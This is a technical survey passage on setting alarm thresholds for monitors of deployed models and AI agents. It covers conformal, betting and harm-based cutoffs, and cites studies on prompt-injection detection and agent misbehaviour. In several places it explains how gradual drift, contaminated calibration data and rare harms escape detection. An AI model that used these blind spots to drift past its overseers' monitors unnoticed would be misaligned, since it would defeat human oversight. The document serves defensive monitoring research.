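| Shiryaev-Roberts | 20,000 | At least 100 days between false alarms, on average | 860 | 860 | 860 |

A cutoff chosen for one kind of guarantee can't be reused for the other. A cutoff of 20 on an e-process gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The same cutoff on the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, with the multipliers above, gives a false alarm every 20 to 34 actions on average, or at least five a day.

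The average run length is easier to choose than a significance level, because a team can say how many needless investigations a year it would accept. But a false alarm can come much sooner than the average. If false alarms are 100 days apart on average, the chance of one in the first thirty days is about a quarter.

It also leaves open how large a change matters. Shin and colleagues illustrate both choices with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. They defined an improvement worth detecting as a rise in the average point margin from −1 or less to more than 1. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

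### Cutoffs in recent tests of models and agents

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models as this kind of change detection, where the prompts, the model, its tools or its refusal policy may drift. The tests published since late 2025 use cutoffs set in very different ways.

Li's own monitor uses e-processes. On the first dataset, the grader scores answers on five criteria and can become more lenient or harsher on each, so the monitor runs ten bets in parallel. A bet must reach 10/0.1 = 100 to raise an alarm, which keeps the overall false alarm probability at 10%. The monitor raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor detected the switch in 97% of streams. Page-Hinkley, a relative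 of CUSUM whose threshold was calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, detected the switch in 8%, no more often than it raised false alarms. On the second dataset, Li's monitor detected the switch in 83% of streams and Page-Hinkley in 40%. The cutoff of 100 controls false alarms but doesn't reflect how much leniency matters. A companion monitor for the quality of the graded system does allow a drop of 0.05, but only to absorb noise in the baseline.

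*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for more than four months. The method compares the probabilities a model assigns to its output in two adjacent windows of 24 samples. It reports a change when the resulting statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

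With over 500,000 checks, the study had reason to set a limit as high as 12 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a limit of three would have produced around 700 false alarms, and a limit of 12 practically none. If the statistic has heavy tails, the protection is weaker, since Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1 check in 144 exceeds the limit. The true false alarm rate is hard to establish because providers rarely confirm changes. Two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

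*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to minimize the sum of the false alarm and miss probabilities. If both distributions are known, the best rule raises an alarm as soon as the data are more likely under the changed model than under the old one, so the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 20. This treats a false alarm and a missed change as equally bad. That may be reasonable for a single check before a purchase, but an hourly monitor with this cutoff would raise false alarms very often.

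*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies Shewhart's method to groups of interacting agents, with limits of 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, these limits give average run lengths of about 22, 370 and 1.7 million points. In the paper's simulations, limits computed from a fixed early period raised alarms when agents were only learning new facts. Limits computed from the most recent 200 steps avoided this, but an agent that turned against the others over 800 steps mostly stayed within them.

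*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests agents before release with Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The operator chooses an acceptable pass rate, the smallest drop worth detecting, a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β. After each trial, the test updates the likelihood ratio of the lower pass rate to the acceptable one. It fails the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and passes it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, these boundaries are 18 and 0.105. The chosen error rates determine both boundaries, and the drop worth detecting is an explicit business decision. For an acceptable pass rate of 90% and a drop of ten points, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 trials whether or not the agent has regressed, but its worked example gives 52 and 34.

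The experiments provide little evidence of how well these boundaries work. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time, compared with 100 for a fixed-size test, but every agent passed every trial. Bhardwaj also reports a "power" of 86% for a second test, which compares summaries of the agent's tool use, output length and cost. That test's cutoff comes from the F-distribution and adjusts properly for sample size. But the experiments contained no deliberately introduced regressions, so the 86% could equally be a false alarm rate.

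Wald's test also stops once it reaches a decision, so each new release needs a new test. A team that ships thirty harmless updates and tests each at the 5% level can again have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj suggests CUSUM for continuous monitoring of deployed agents but leaves that monitoring to future work.

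## Conformal cutoffs taken from past scores

An operator with months of logs can set a cutoff from the agent's own past scores. The monitor computes the divergence score for many past windows of normal operation and raises an alarm when a new score is higher than nearly all of them. Statisticians call such a cutoff conformal. It requires no chi-square formula and no estimate of how strongly actions in a conversation are correlated. However, the new window must be comparable with the old ones, and windows in agent logs often aren't comparable.

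### Ranking a new score

The support agent takes 200 actions a day, so a day is a convenient window. The operator fixes the reference shares from the first four weeks of the log, then computes the PSI between those shares and each of the next n days. These n scores are the calibration set. For every later day, the monitor computes the same score and its conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

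The alarm goes off when p is at most α. With 199 past days and an α of 5%, this happens when at most nine past scores are at least as high as the new one, so the cutoff is the 190th smallest past score.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this p-value in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Its validity depends only on ranks. If the new day is no different from the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places, so it has a 10/200 chance of landing in the top ten. This works for any score, including Rath's stability index and Bhardwaj's drift score. Correlated actions raise the past scores as much as the new one, so the cutoff rises too. An unlucky reference window affects all 200 scores equally, so it no longer causes a string of false alarms.

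With n past windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% cutoff needs at least 19 windows and a 1% cutoff at least 99. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language model agents that plan machine maintenance, has the same minimum of 19, but counts whole maintenance histories instead of days.

The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 200 scores is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it.

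### What the 5% covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The false alarm rate for the one set the operator has may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of this rate when the windows are independent and the scores have no ties. It is a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects this result, which predates the term "conformal", to work on tolerance regions from the 1940s.

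With 199 past days, the parameters are 10 and 190, which give a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. In nine out of ten calibration sets, the true rate lies between roughly 2.8% and 7.8%, so two operators using the same software and settings might get different results, one with a false alarm every 36 days and the other with one every 13.

An operator can choose a cutoff that keeps the true false alarm rate below a limit with a stated confidence, rather than only on average. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses 95% confidence. At a limit of 5%, this takes at least 59 independent past windows, compared with 19 for a limit on the average rate. With 199 windows, the cutoff rises from the 190th to the 195th smallest score. The higher cutoff lowers the average false alarm rate to 2.5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

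None of this guarantees that the monitor will detect changes better than chance. A score drawn at random, without using the log, would have a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and would detect 5% of changes. For the support agent, a single day's PSI passes the cutoff about 40% of the time when refunds rise from 5% to 8%. But with windows of 50 actions, so many past windows would lack refunds that the cutoff, the 190th smallest PSI, would be infinite. The alarm could then never go off, though the false alarm guarantee would still hold.

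Like Amazon's learned bands, the cutoff does not measure harm. It defines normal as whatever the agent has usually done, so an agent that starts making better decisions can trigger the alarm as easily as one that starts making worse ones.

### How agent logs break exchangeability

An operator who wants smoother scores might compute PSI over the last seven days and update it daily. Neighboring windows then share six days of data, so 199 scores cover only 29 separate weeks. High scores come in runs, and the actual false alarm rate varies roughly twice as widely around 5%. The simplest remedy is to use windows that don't overlap.

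**Shared users and repeated attempts.** A customer with a lost parcel may write on Monday and again on Tuesday, which links the two days. The problem is worse if the monitor scores conversations separately, because a customer with twenty conversations then counts as twenty observations. Repeated attempts at one task also raise the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated looks do. Gao calculates that with ten independent attempts, each at a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor raises a false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks. The remedy is to give each independent unit one score. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), on a robot monitor, takes the highest score in each run for this reason, but still doesn't assume that the conformal guarantee holds.

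**Seasonal demand.** Suppose the agent's mix of actions is always different on Saturdays, so that every Saturday scores higher than every other day. About 28 of the 199 past days are Saturdays. The cutoff is the tenth highest score, so a new Saturday passes it with a probability of 10/29, or 34%, and any other day never does. The average across the week is still about 5%, but the monitor is nearly useless on every day. Calibrating Saturdays separately fixes this once the log contains 19 of them. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the messages that AI agents exchange in power grids, similarly calibrates each class of claim separately. This method can't handle the first December in a log that began in March, because the log has no earlier December days to calibrate on.

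**Model and prompt updates.** After an update, the calibration set still describes the old agent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured the effect by replacing a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion. Against a target miss rate of 10%, the new model's miss rate was 16.4% when calibrated on the old model's scores and 9.9% with fresh calibration data. For the support agent, collecting a fresh set of 199 days takes more than six months, which is longer than many teams go between prompt edits. Windows of 50 actions would cut this to seven weeks but make each score noisier.

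**Bad behavior in the calibration set** usually makes alarms too rare. If 20 of the 199 past days contain the same misbehavior and have the highest scores, the cutoff falls in the middle of them, and a new day of that misbehavior has only a 10 in 21 chance of triggering an alarm. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that contamination lowers the false alarm rate whenever bad cases tend to score higher than good ones, and confirmed this on nine datasets.

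Deleting the highest scores raises the false alarm rate if they were harmless. Removing the top ten from a clean set of 199 and recalculating the cutoff nearly doubles the rate, to 9.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person inspect the highest-scoring cases, for example the top 50, and deleting only those that turn out to be bad. For the support agent, that means reading the logs of a few dozen days.

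### Weighting the past by its relevance

If the operator knows how conditions have changed, the past scores can still be useful. A weighted conformal p-value counts each past case in proportion to how much more common such cases have become:

p = (w_new + sum of wᵢ over past scores at least as high as the new one) / (w_new + sum of all wᵢ)

Suppose a monitor scores conversations, and the share about damaged parcels rises from 10% to 20%. Past conversations about damaged parcels get a weight of 2, and all others get a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89. The cutoff then accounts for the additional high scores that come with more damaged parcels. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

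In practice, the operator has to estimate these weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell recent cases from old ones and converting its output into ratios. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) did this on benchmark data for particle searches, where the calibration events came from a neighboring energy range and so weren't exchangeable with the events under test. The unweighted p-values were visibly wrong, and weighting corrected them.

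The weights adjust for changes in demand if the operator gives the classifier only the customers' requests. If the inputs also include the agent's actions or the divergence score itself, the classifier can learn that refunds have become common and give past refunds more weight. The monitor would then adjust for the increase in refunds instead of detecting it.

### Recalibrating, and the drift that slips through

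Another response is to let the cutoff move. In adaptive conformal methods, the cutoff q goes up after an alarm and down after a quiet window. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyzes the simplest version:

new q = q + η · (A − α)

Here A is 1 if the window raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. As long as the cutoff stays within some range, the long-run share of alarms equals α for any sequence of scores, without the exchangeability assumption that the ordinary guarantee needs. But this also holds when the agent has gone wrong, because the update rule still forces the alarm rate back to α.

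Atarmla shows how much warning a fault can produce before this happens. If the scores jump by δ and stay there, they cause δ/η extra alarms in total, give or take one. If the scores rise steadily by c per window, the alarm rate increases by c/η, no matter how high they eventually go.

Suppose the score is the support agent's daily refund share, α is 5% and η is half a percentage point. If refunds jump from 5% to 8%, the monitor raises about six extra alarms, most of them close together, and then returns to its normal rate. If refunds instead rise by 0.01 points a day, they reach 8% after 300 days and also cause about six extra alarms, but these are spread over ten months in which an unchanged agent would have caused 15 anyway. In Atarmla's simulation, with a target rate of 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations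 never raised it above 14%.

The drift is hard to spot, but it does show in the number of alarms, which the moving cutoff makes steadier than it would be for independent days. By Atarmla's approximation, the count over 300 days has a standard deviation of a little over one, compared with almost four for independent days, so someone who knows this should notice 21 alarms instead of 15. An easier check is to plot the cutoff, which has risen by three points.

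No monitor can fully avoid the problem if it has to accept some drift as normal. Suppose it must tolerate a refund share that rises or falls by up to v per day. If falling demand lowers the share by v per day while a fault raises it by 2v, the log looks exactly like a tolerated rise of v. Atarmla proves that any monitor that keeps its false alarm rate at α for all tolerated drifts detects such a fault with probability at most α. AWS's rolling baseline can miss faults in the same way.

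*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested three families of detectors on reinforcement learning agents whose observations drifted gradually. According to Atarmla's summary, a sharp boundary separated the drift that the detectors absorbed from the drift they caught, and some agents failed before any detector raised an alarm.

### Betting on the ranks

A daily test at the 5% level raises many false alarms over a year, as any repeated test does. Conformal test martingales solve this by betting on the p-values. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that each new score is ranked among all scores so far and ties are broken at random. A bettor who expects high scores, and hence small p-values, can multiply their wealth by

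1 − (p − 0.5)

for each window. This is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for one of 0.9, and it averages 1 if nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, split the starting money equally among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet, then moved 1% of it among these options at each step. Even if the support agent changed so drastically that every day's score ranked near the top, this bettor would still need about fifteen days to reach 100. Scoring each conversation instead of each day would make detection much faster.

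Vovk and colleagues tested the method on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, then gave them 1,000 more white wines followed by red ones. With the alarm threshold at 100, the median delay was 29 wines for a score that measured how unusual a wine's chemistry was, 55 for the signed prediction error of a neural network, and 720 for the absolute error of a support vector model. All three scores had the same cutoff and 1% guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't reflect the 25-fold difference in delay.

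In some runs, the wealth eventually stopped growing after the switch because red wines had entered the pool of past scores and become, in the researchers' words, "a new normal". Keeping the pool fixed prevents this, but then all the p-values depend on the same past scores and are no longer independent. If those scores happen to be low, every later score looks high, and the wealth can grow large even though nothing has changed. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new scores as past ones, this dependence raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's test for combining p-values from the nominal 5% to 20.5% in large samples.

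Researchers have found two ways to make bets fair again with a fixed pool. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of the next rank, given the ranks so far. With 199 past scores, the first new score has a 5% chance of landing in the top ten places. If 11 of the first 100 new scores have landed there, the chance for the next one is (10 + 11)/(200 + 100), or 7%, even if nothing has changed, so a fair bet must use odds based on 7%.

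The other way is to deduct an amount from the return on every bet, large enough to cover the likely error in the pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes and improves this method. In its simplest form, the bet becomes profitable only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of past scores in the pool and δ is the accepted chance that the pool is misleading. With 199 past scores and a δ of 5%, that is 0.096. The support agent's shift has a total variation of 0.05, so if the monitor scores single actions, the shift can't move the average p-value by more than 0.05. The pool would need about 740 actions before the bet could be profitable. With an alarm at 20 and a δ of 5%, the total false alarm probability can also reach 9.75%, which is higher than the cutoff alone suggests.

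Liu and colleagues also start new bettors over time, an option that Shin and colleagues had noted. After 4,000 to 8,000 observations without a change, their monitor detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales. Detection delay grows logarithmically under this approach, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable for any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms.

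### WATCH and harmless shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale tests whether anything has changed, so a harmless change can set it off. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines martingales with weighting to avoid this. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's records. An increase in young adult patients would be harmless, because the model handles such patients well and their risk is low. A large increase in elderly patients compared with the training data could be harmful, and so could a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

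WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The main one tracks the model's errors, and the other tracks only the inputs, here the patients. When the input martingale passes a set level, a classifier starts to estimate how the mix of patients has changed, and the main martingale switches to weighted p-values.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays low | Harmless shift in inputs |
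| Detects a change | Raises an alarm | Inputs too different for weighting to correct |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Same inputs, different outcomes |

Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on data from a survey of medical spending, starting after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. On images, the weighted martingale did not raise an alarm when brightness changed slightly, but it did when 70% of the images had severe brightness changes.

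When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 116, 190 and 173 observations on three datasets, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An earlier method that tracks the error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803 observations. The advantage shrank when the researchers instead limited false alarms to one in 20,000 observations. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the best competing method took 111, 154 and 193.

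WATCH comes closer than the other conformal methods to a cutoff that separates harmless changes from harmful ones, but it doesn't measure harm. Its alarm means the errors, after weighting, no longer look as expected. A microbe that became less dangerous could also trigger it. The main martingale also needs true outcomes. For the support agent, someone would have to judge whether each refund was justified. Alternatively, the operator could monitor the agent's action given the request, which would reveal a change in policy but not whether the policy was good.

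The theory also needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent under general conditions, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The paper's main setting meets this condition, so its experiments remain valid. A support log may not meet it, because a customer who gets a bad answer often asks the same question again right away. Prinster and colleagues leave tests on AI agents to future work.

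### How the guarantees held up on language model agents

Gao's study is the most informative test so far. It calibrated monitors that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), setting cutoffs to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows the main activation monitor's results on new cases.

| What the monitor predicts | Independent safe cases for calibration | False alarms / detections, 5% limit | False alarms / detections, 10% limit |
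|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 372 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 100 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | No cutoff possible | No cutoff possible |

The limits held for the two monitors that judged single requests. For the agent facing planted instructions, the 10% cutoff raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so differences between the calibration and test tasks probably caused it. At the 5% limit, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 attacks. A related monitor ranked attacks above safe runs 92% of the time but caught none at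 that limit, because its few highest-scoring safe cases set the cutoff above every attack's score. For the browser agent, the study had 23 independent task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 that even a 10% limit requires.

The average false alarm rate also hid differences between kinds of task. At the 5% limit, a monitor that read only the visible text raised false alarms in 2 of the 75 safe cases. Both were among the 14 or so cases set in Slack, so the rate for those cases was 14%.

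Other tests also show that the guarantee holds while the data resemble the calibration set but can fail badly otherwise. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* reports alarms in 2.1% of simulated streams whose miss rate was exactly at the allowed level, against a limit of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) replayed real agent logs to test cutoffs that block tool calls influenced by untrusted text. When a cutoff fixed under one kind of attack was applied to others, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case, while cutoffs calibrated separately for each field of the tool call kept violations within the limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrated a robot monitor on familiar tasks and used it on new ones. Exchangeability then holds only approximately, as the paper notes, and the method relies on the observation that successful runs scored similarly on both.

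## Cutoffs derived from harm

A conformal cutoff has the same false alarm rate whether the score tracks misdirected payments or changes in punctuation. To base a cutoff on harm, an operator has to know how much damage an agent can do while its score stays below the cutoff. Keeping a divergence score below a cutoff limits that damage, but the limit is too loose to be of much use for rare harms.

### What a low score rules out

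Total variation distance has the most direct link to harm, because the probability of any event defined by the logged categories can't have changed by more than that distance. If each action costs between 0 and B dollars, depending only on its category, the average cost per action can't have risen by more than B times the total variation. The support agent's shift has a total variation of 0.05, so if refunds cost $40 and other actions cost nothing, the average cost can have risen by at most $2 per action. The actual increase is $1.20.

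PSI provides a limit too, by way of Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most √(KL/2). PSI is the sum of the two KL divergences, so the smaller of them is at most half of PSI, and therefore

TV ≤ ½ · √PSI

At a PSI of 0.1, an event's probability can thus have changed by up to 16 percentage points, and at a PSI of 0.25, by up to 25. Real changes can come close to this limit. For example, if an action rises from 42% to 57.7% of the total and all other actions shrink proportionally, the PSI is just under 0.1.

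An operator can also use the inequality in reverse to set a cutoff from the largest acceptable change. A true PSI of at most 4h² guarantees that no event's probability changes by more than h. The cutoff is 0.0004 for a change of one percentage point and 0.000004 for a tenth of a point. But with four categories and two windows of equal size, sampling noise alone pushes the measured PSI above 0.0004 in more than 5% of comparisons unless each window has at least 39,000 actions, which is over six months of the support agent's work. For a tenth of a point, each window would need 3.9 million actions, or more than fifty years of work.

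All of this assumes that the harm is visible in the monitored distribution. If the support agent keeps refunding 5% of the time but starts sending the money to the wrong accounts, PSI and total variation are both zero. The limit also holds for harms that the log doesn't record, but only if each category of action stays as dangerous as before.

### A harm that starts at one in a thousand

Suppose that one action in 1,000 reveals a customer's data to a stranger, and that the monitor compares just two categories, leaks and everything else. With a past rate q and a current rate p,

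PSI = (p − q) · [ln(p/q) − ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

| Leaks per 1,000 actions | PSI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 0.099 |
| 61 | 0.25 |

At 200 actions a day, leaks can rise from six a month to about 180, a thirtyfold increase, before PSI reaches 0.1. When a rare event becomes r times as common, PSI is roughly q(r − 1) · ln r, where q is the event's original rate. The rarer the event is at first, the more it can multiply before PSI reaches a fixed cutoff.

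Counting leaks works far better with the same data. If there are normally six leaks a month and the operator investigates at twelve, about 2% of normal months trigger a false alarm, and the monitor detects a doubled leak rate in the first month about 54% of the time.

Refunds are less rare, but they raise the same problem. In the running example, refunds increase by 60% while PSI is only 0.022, which is in the "no change" band. Moving 6.5 points from lookups to replies gives the same PSI but adds no refunds, so no cutoff on PSI can separate the two cases. An operator who can afford an extra $100 a day in refunds of $40 each should set the cutoff on the refund share itself, at 6.25%.

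### Pricing the two errors

A tolerance states how much harm is acceptable, but the operator still has to decide how much evidence of harm justifies an alarm. Decision theory answers this by putting a price on each error. After seeing the data, an alarm has an expected cost equal to the cost of a false alarm times the probability that nothing has changed. Staying silent has an expected cost equal to the cost of a miss times the probability that something has. By Bayes' theorem, the alarm is the cheaper choice when

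likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × prior probability of no change) / (cost of a miss × prior probability of change)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the agent has changed, divided by the probability of the same data if it hasn't. The cutoff of 1 in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* is the special case in which the two products are equal.

Suppose a shop checks every day whether refunds have risen from 5% to 8% of its agent's 200 actions. An investigation takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour. If the agent has changed, it issues six extra refunds each day the change continues. Past incidents suggest a 2% chance that the agent has changed by any given morning.

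| Average refund | Cost of a missed day | Cutoff on the likelihood ratio | Refunds needed for an alarm | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $24 | 204 | 24 | 0.007% | 3% |
| $40 | $240 | 20 | 19 | 0.6% | 25% |
| $400 | $2,400 | 2 | 15 | 7.8% | 64% |

The shift and its PSI are the same in every row. The shop with $4 refunds almost never investigates, which is right for a loss of $24 a day. The low power on a single day matters less than it seems, because after a day without an investigation, the updated probability of a change becomes the starting point for the next day.

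The inputs can be rough. Each additional refund multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.65, so an error of a factor of two in any cost moves the alarm by only one or two refunds. Timesheets show what an investigation costs. The cost of a miss is the extra loss per day times the number of days until someone would notice anyway, for instance when the monthly accounts come in. (The table assumes that the monitor gets another chance the next day.)

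The probability of a change is harder to estimate. The suspected changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* average about one per endpoint every 20 months. At that rate, the shop with $40 refunds would need 24 refunds for an alarm instead of 19. But that rate covers only changes to the model, and a team that edits its prompt every week should expect changes far more often.

The method requires inputs that don't exist for some harms. There is no agreed price for a leaked medical record, and a failure that has never happened has no incident history. Computing the likelihood ratio also requires a specific alternative, such as a refund rate of 8%.

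### Monitoring the loss itself

Statisticians have developed tests that skip divergence and track the loss directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, start from a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The null hypothesis is that the average loss has risen by no more than a tolerance ε since the reference period. The monitor raises an alarm when

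lower bound on current loss > upper bound on reference loss + ε

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. If the bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The operator can also set a relative tolerance, such as a 10% increase in the loss, or an absolute limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

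In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas treated a five-point drop in accuracy as significant. With 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimated loss. The observed loss therefore has to rise by about 7.5 points, plus the uncertainty in the current data, before the alarm goes off. An operator who wants to catch a five-point drop soon after it happens needs a smaller tolerance or more reference cases.

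They also tested the method on images. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits distorted in several ways, and the test checked whether its error rate rose by ten points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, the test tracked how often the model's list of candidate labels left out the right one. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful, and fog mattered less when the model could list more candidates, so whether a change in the inputs is harmful can depend on the system.

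When conditions keep changing, this test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which makes it slow to detect late failures. If 5% of an agent's refunds are unjustified for the first 300 days and 15% are unjustified after that, the average doesn't exceed 10% for another 300 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step. This solves the problem but replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a limit on how often they occur.

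Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet on the current loss instead. The wealth in this e-process is

M = Π (1 + λᵢ · (zᵢ − ε))

where zᵢ is the loss on case i, ε is now the highest acceptable loss and λᵢ is the size of the bet. With ε at 10% and λ at 1, each unjustified refund multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each justified one by 0.9. If exactly 10% are unjustified, the average multiplier is 1. If 20% are, the wealth reaches 10 after about 52 refunds, and an alarm at 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false. The 10 controls only false alarms, and harm enters through z and ε.

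Timans and colleagues apply this to every candidate setting of a model's own decision threshold and discard those whose loss has become too high. In one experiment, the share of unfamiliar images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The average loss so far tracked the true loss well, but comparing it with the 10% limit raised too many false alarms. The betting monitors kept false alarms within the permitted rate but detected violations later. In another experiment, a classifier of satellite images was trained on eleven years of data and tested on the next five. Its errors fell slightly in the second test year and then rose sharply, so a monitor fitted to the early trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

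Loss-based monitors also detect larger harms more easily. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay is shorter when the loss increases more. Divergence scores lack this property, because a large but harmless shift triggers them sooner than a small, harmful one.

### Working with few labels or none

Someone has to judge each case before the monitor can compute its loss. For the support agent, that means checking whether each refund was justified. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the work by letting a second model judge most cases and a person check a few. In its simplest form, their estimate is

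loss by the model's judgment on unchecked cases + true loss on checked cases − loss by the model's judgment on checked cases

Suppose the model flags 12% of 300 unchecked refunds as unjustified. On 40 other refunds, the model flags 15% and a person flags 10%. The estimated rate of unjustified refunds is 12 + 10 − 15 = 7%. Adding the person's rate and subtracting the model's rate on those 40 refunds removes the model's bias on average, so the false alarm guarantee holds however bad the model is. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier, and the method then gives the model less weight.

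Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one checked and fifteen unchecked cases per step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and the true loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only the checked cases. With GPT-4.1 as a better judge, it came at about step 450, still 170 steps after the violation. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most operators would want a lower chance of false alarms, which would lengthen the delay.

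*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no labels after deployment. The method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, then uses labeled data to find a cutoff on the predicted error that separates bad cases from good ones. In deployment, the monitor counts how many cases exceed this cutoff. The predictions can be poor as long as they rank most cases correctly by error. In the main experiments, the predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in errors.

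The false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that good cases that look bad don't become more common, which nobody can check without labels. If the shop starts selling in a new country and the second model flags those refunds as suspicious, the monitor may raise an alarm about good decisions. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their data.

In thousands of artificial shifts, their monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A method that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They apparently scored each method against the results that the same method gave with true labels, so the two methods had different lists of harmful shifts. On US census data, they trained a model to predict income in each state and applied it to the other states and later years. Their monitor detected only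 48% of the harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. The averaging method detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

### Conformal risk control

The conformal methods of the previous section limit how often a new score exceeds the cutoff. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalize this from a frequency to the average of any bounded loss. They require that the loss can only fall as the cutoff becomes more cautious. Given n past cases and a maximum loss of B, they choose the least cautious cutoff for which

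(total loss on past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B accounts for the largest possible loss on the next case. If the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

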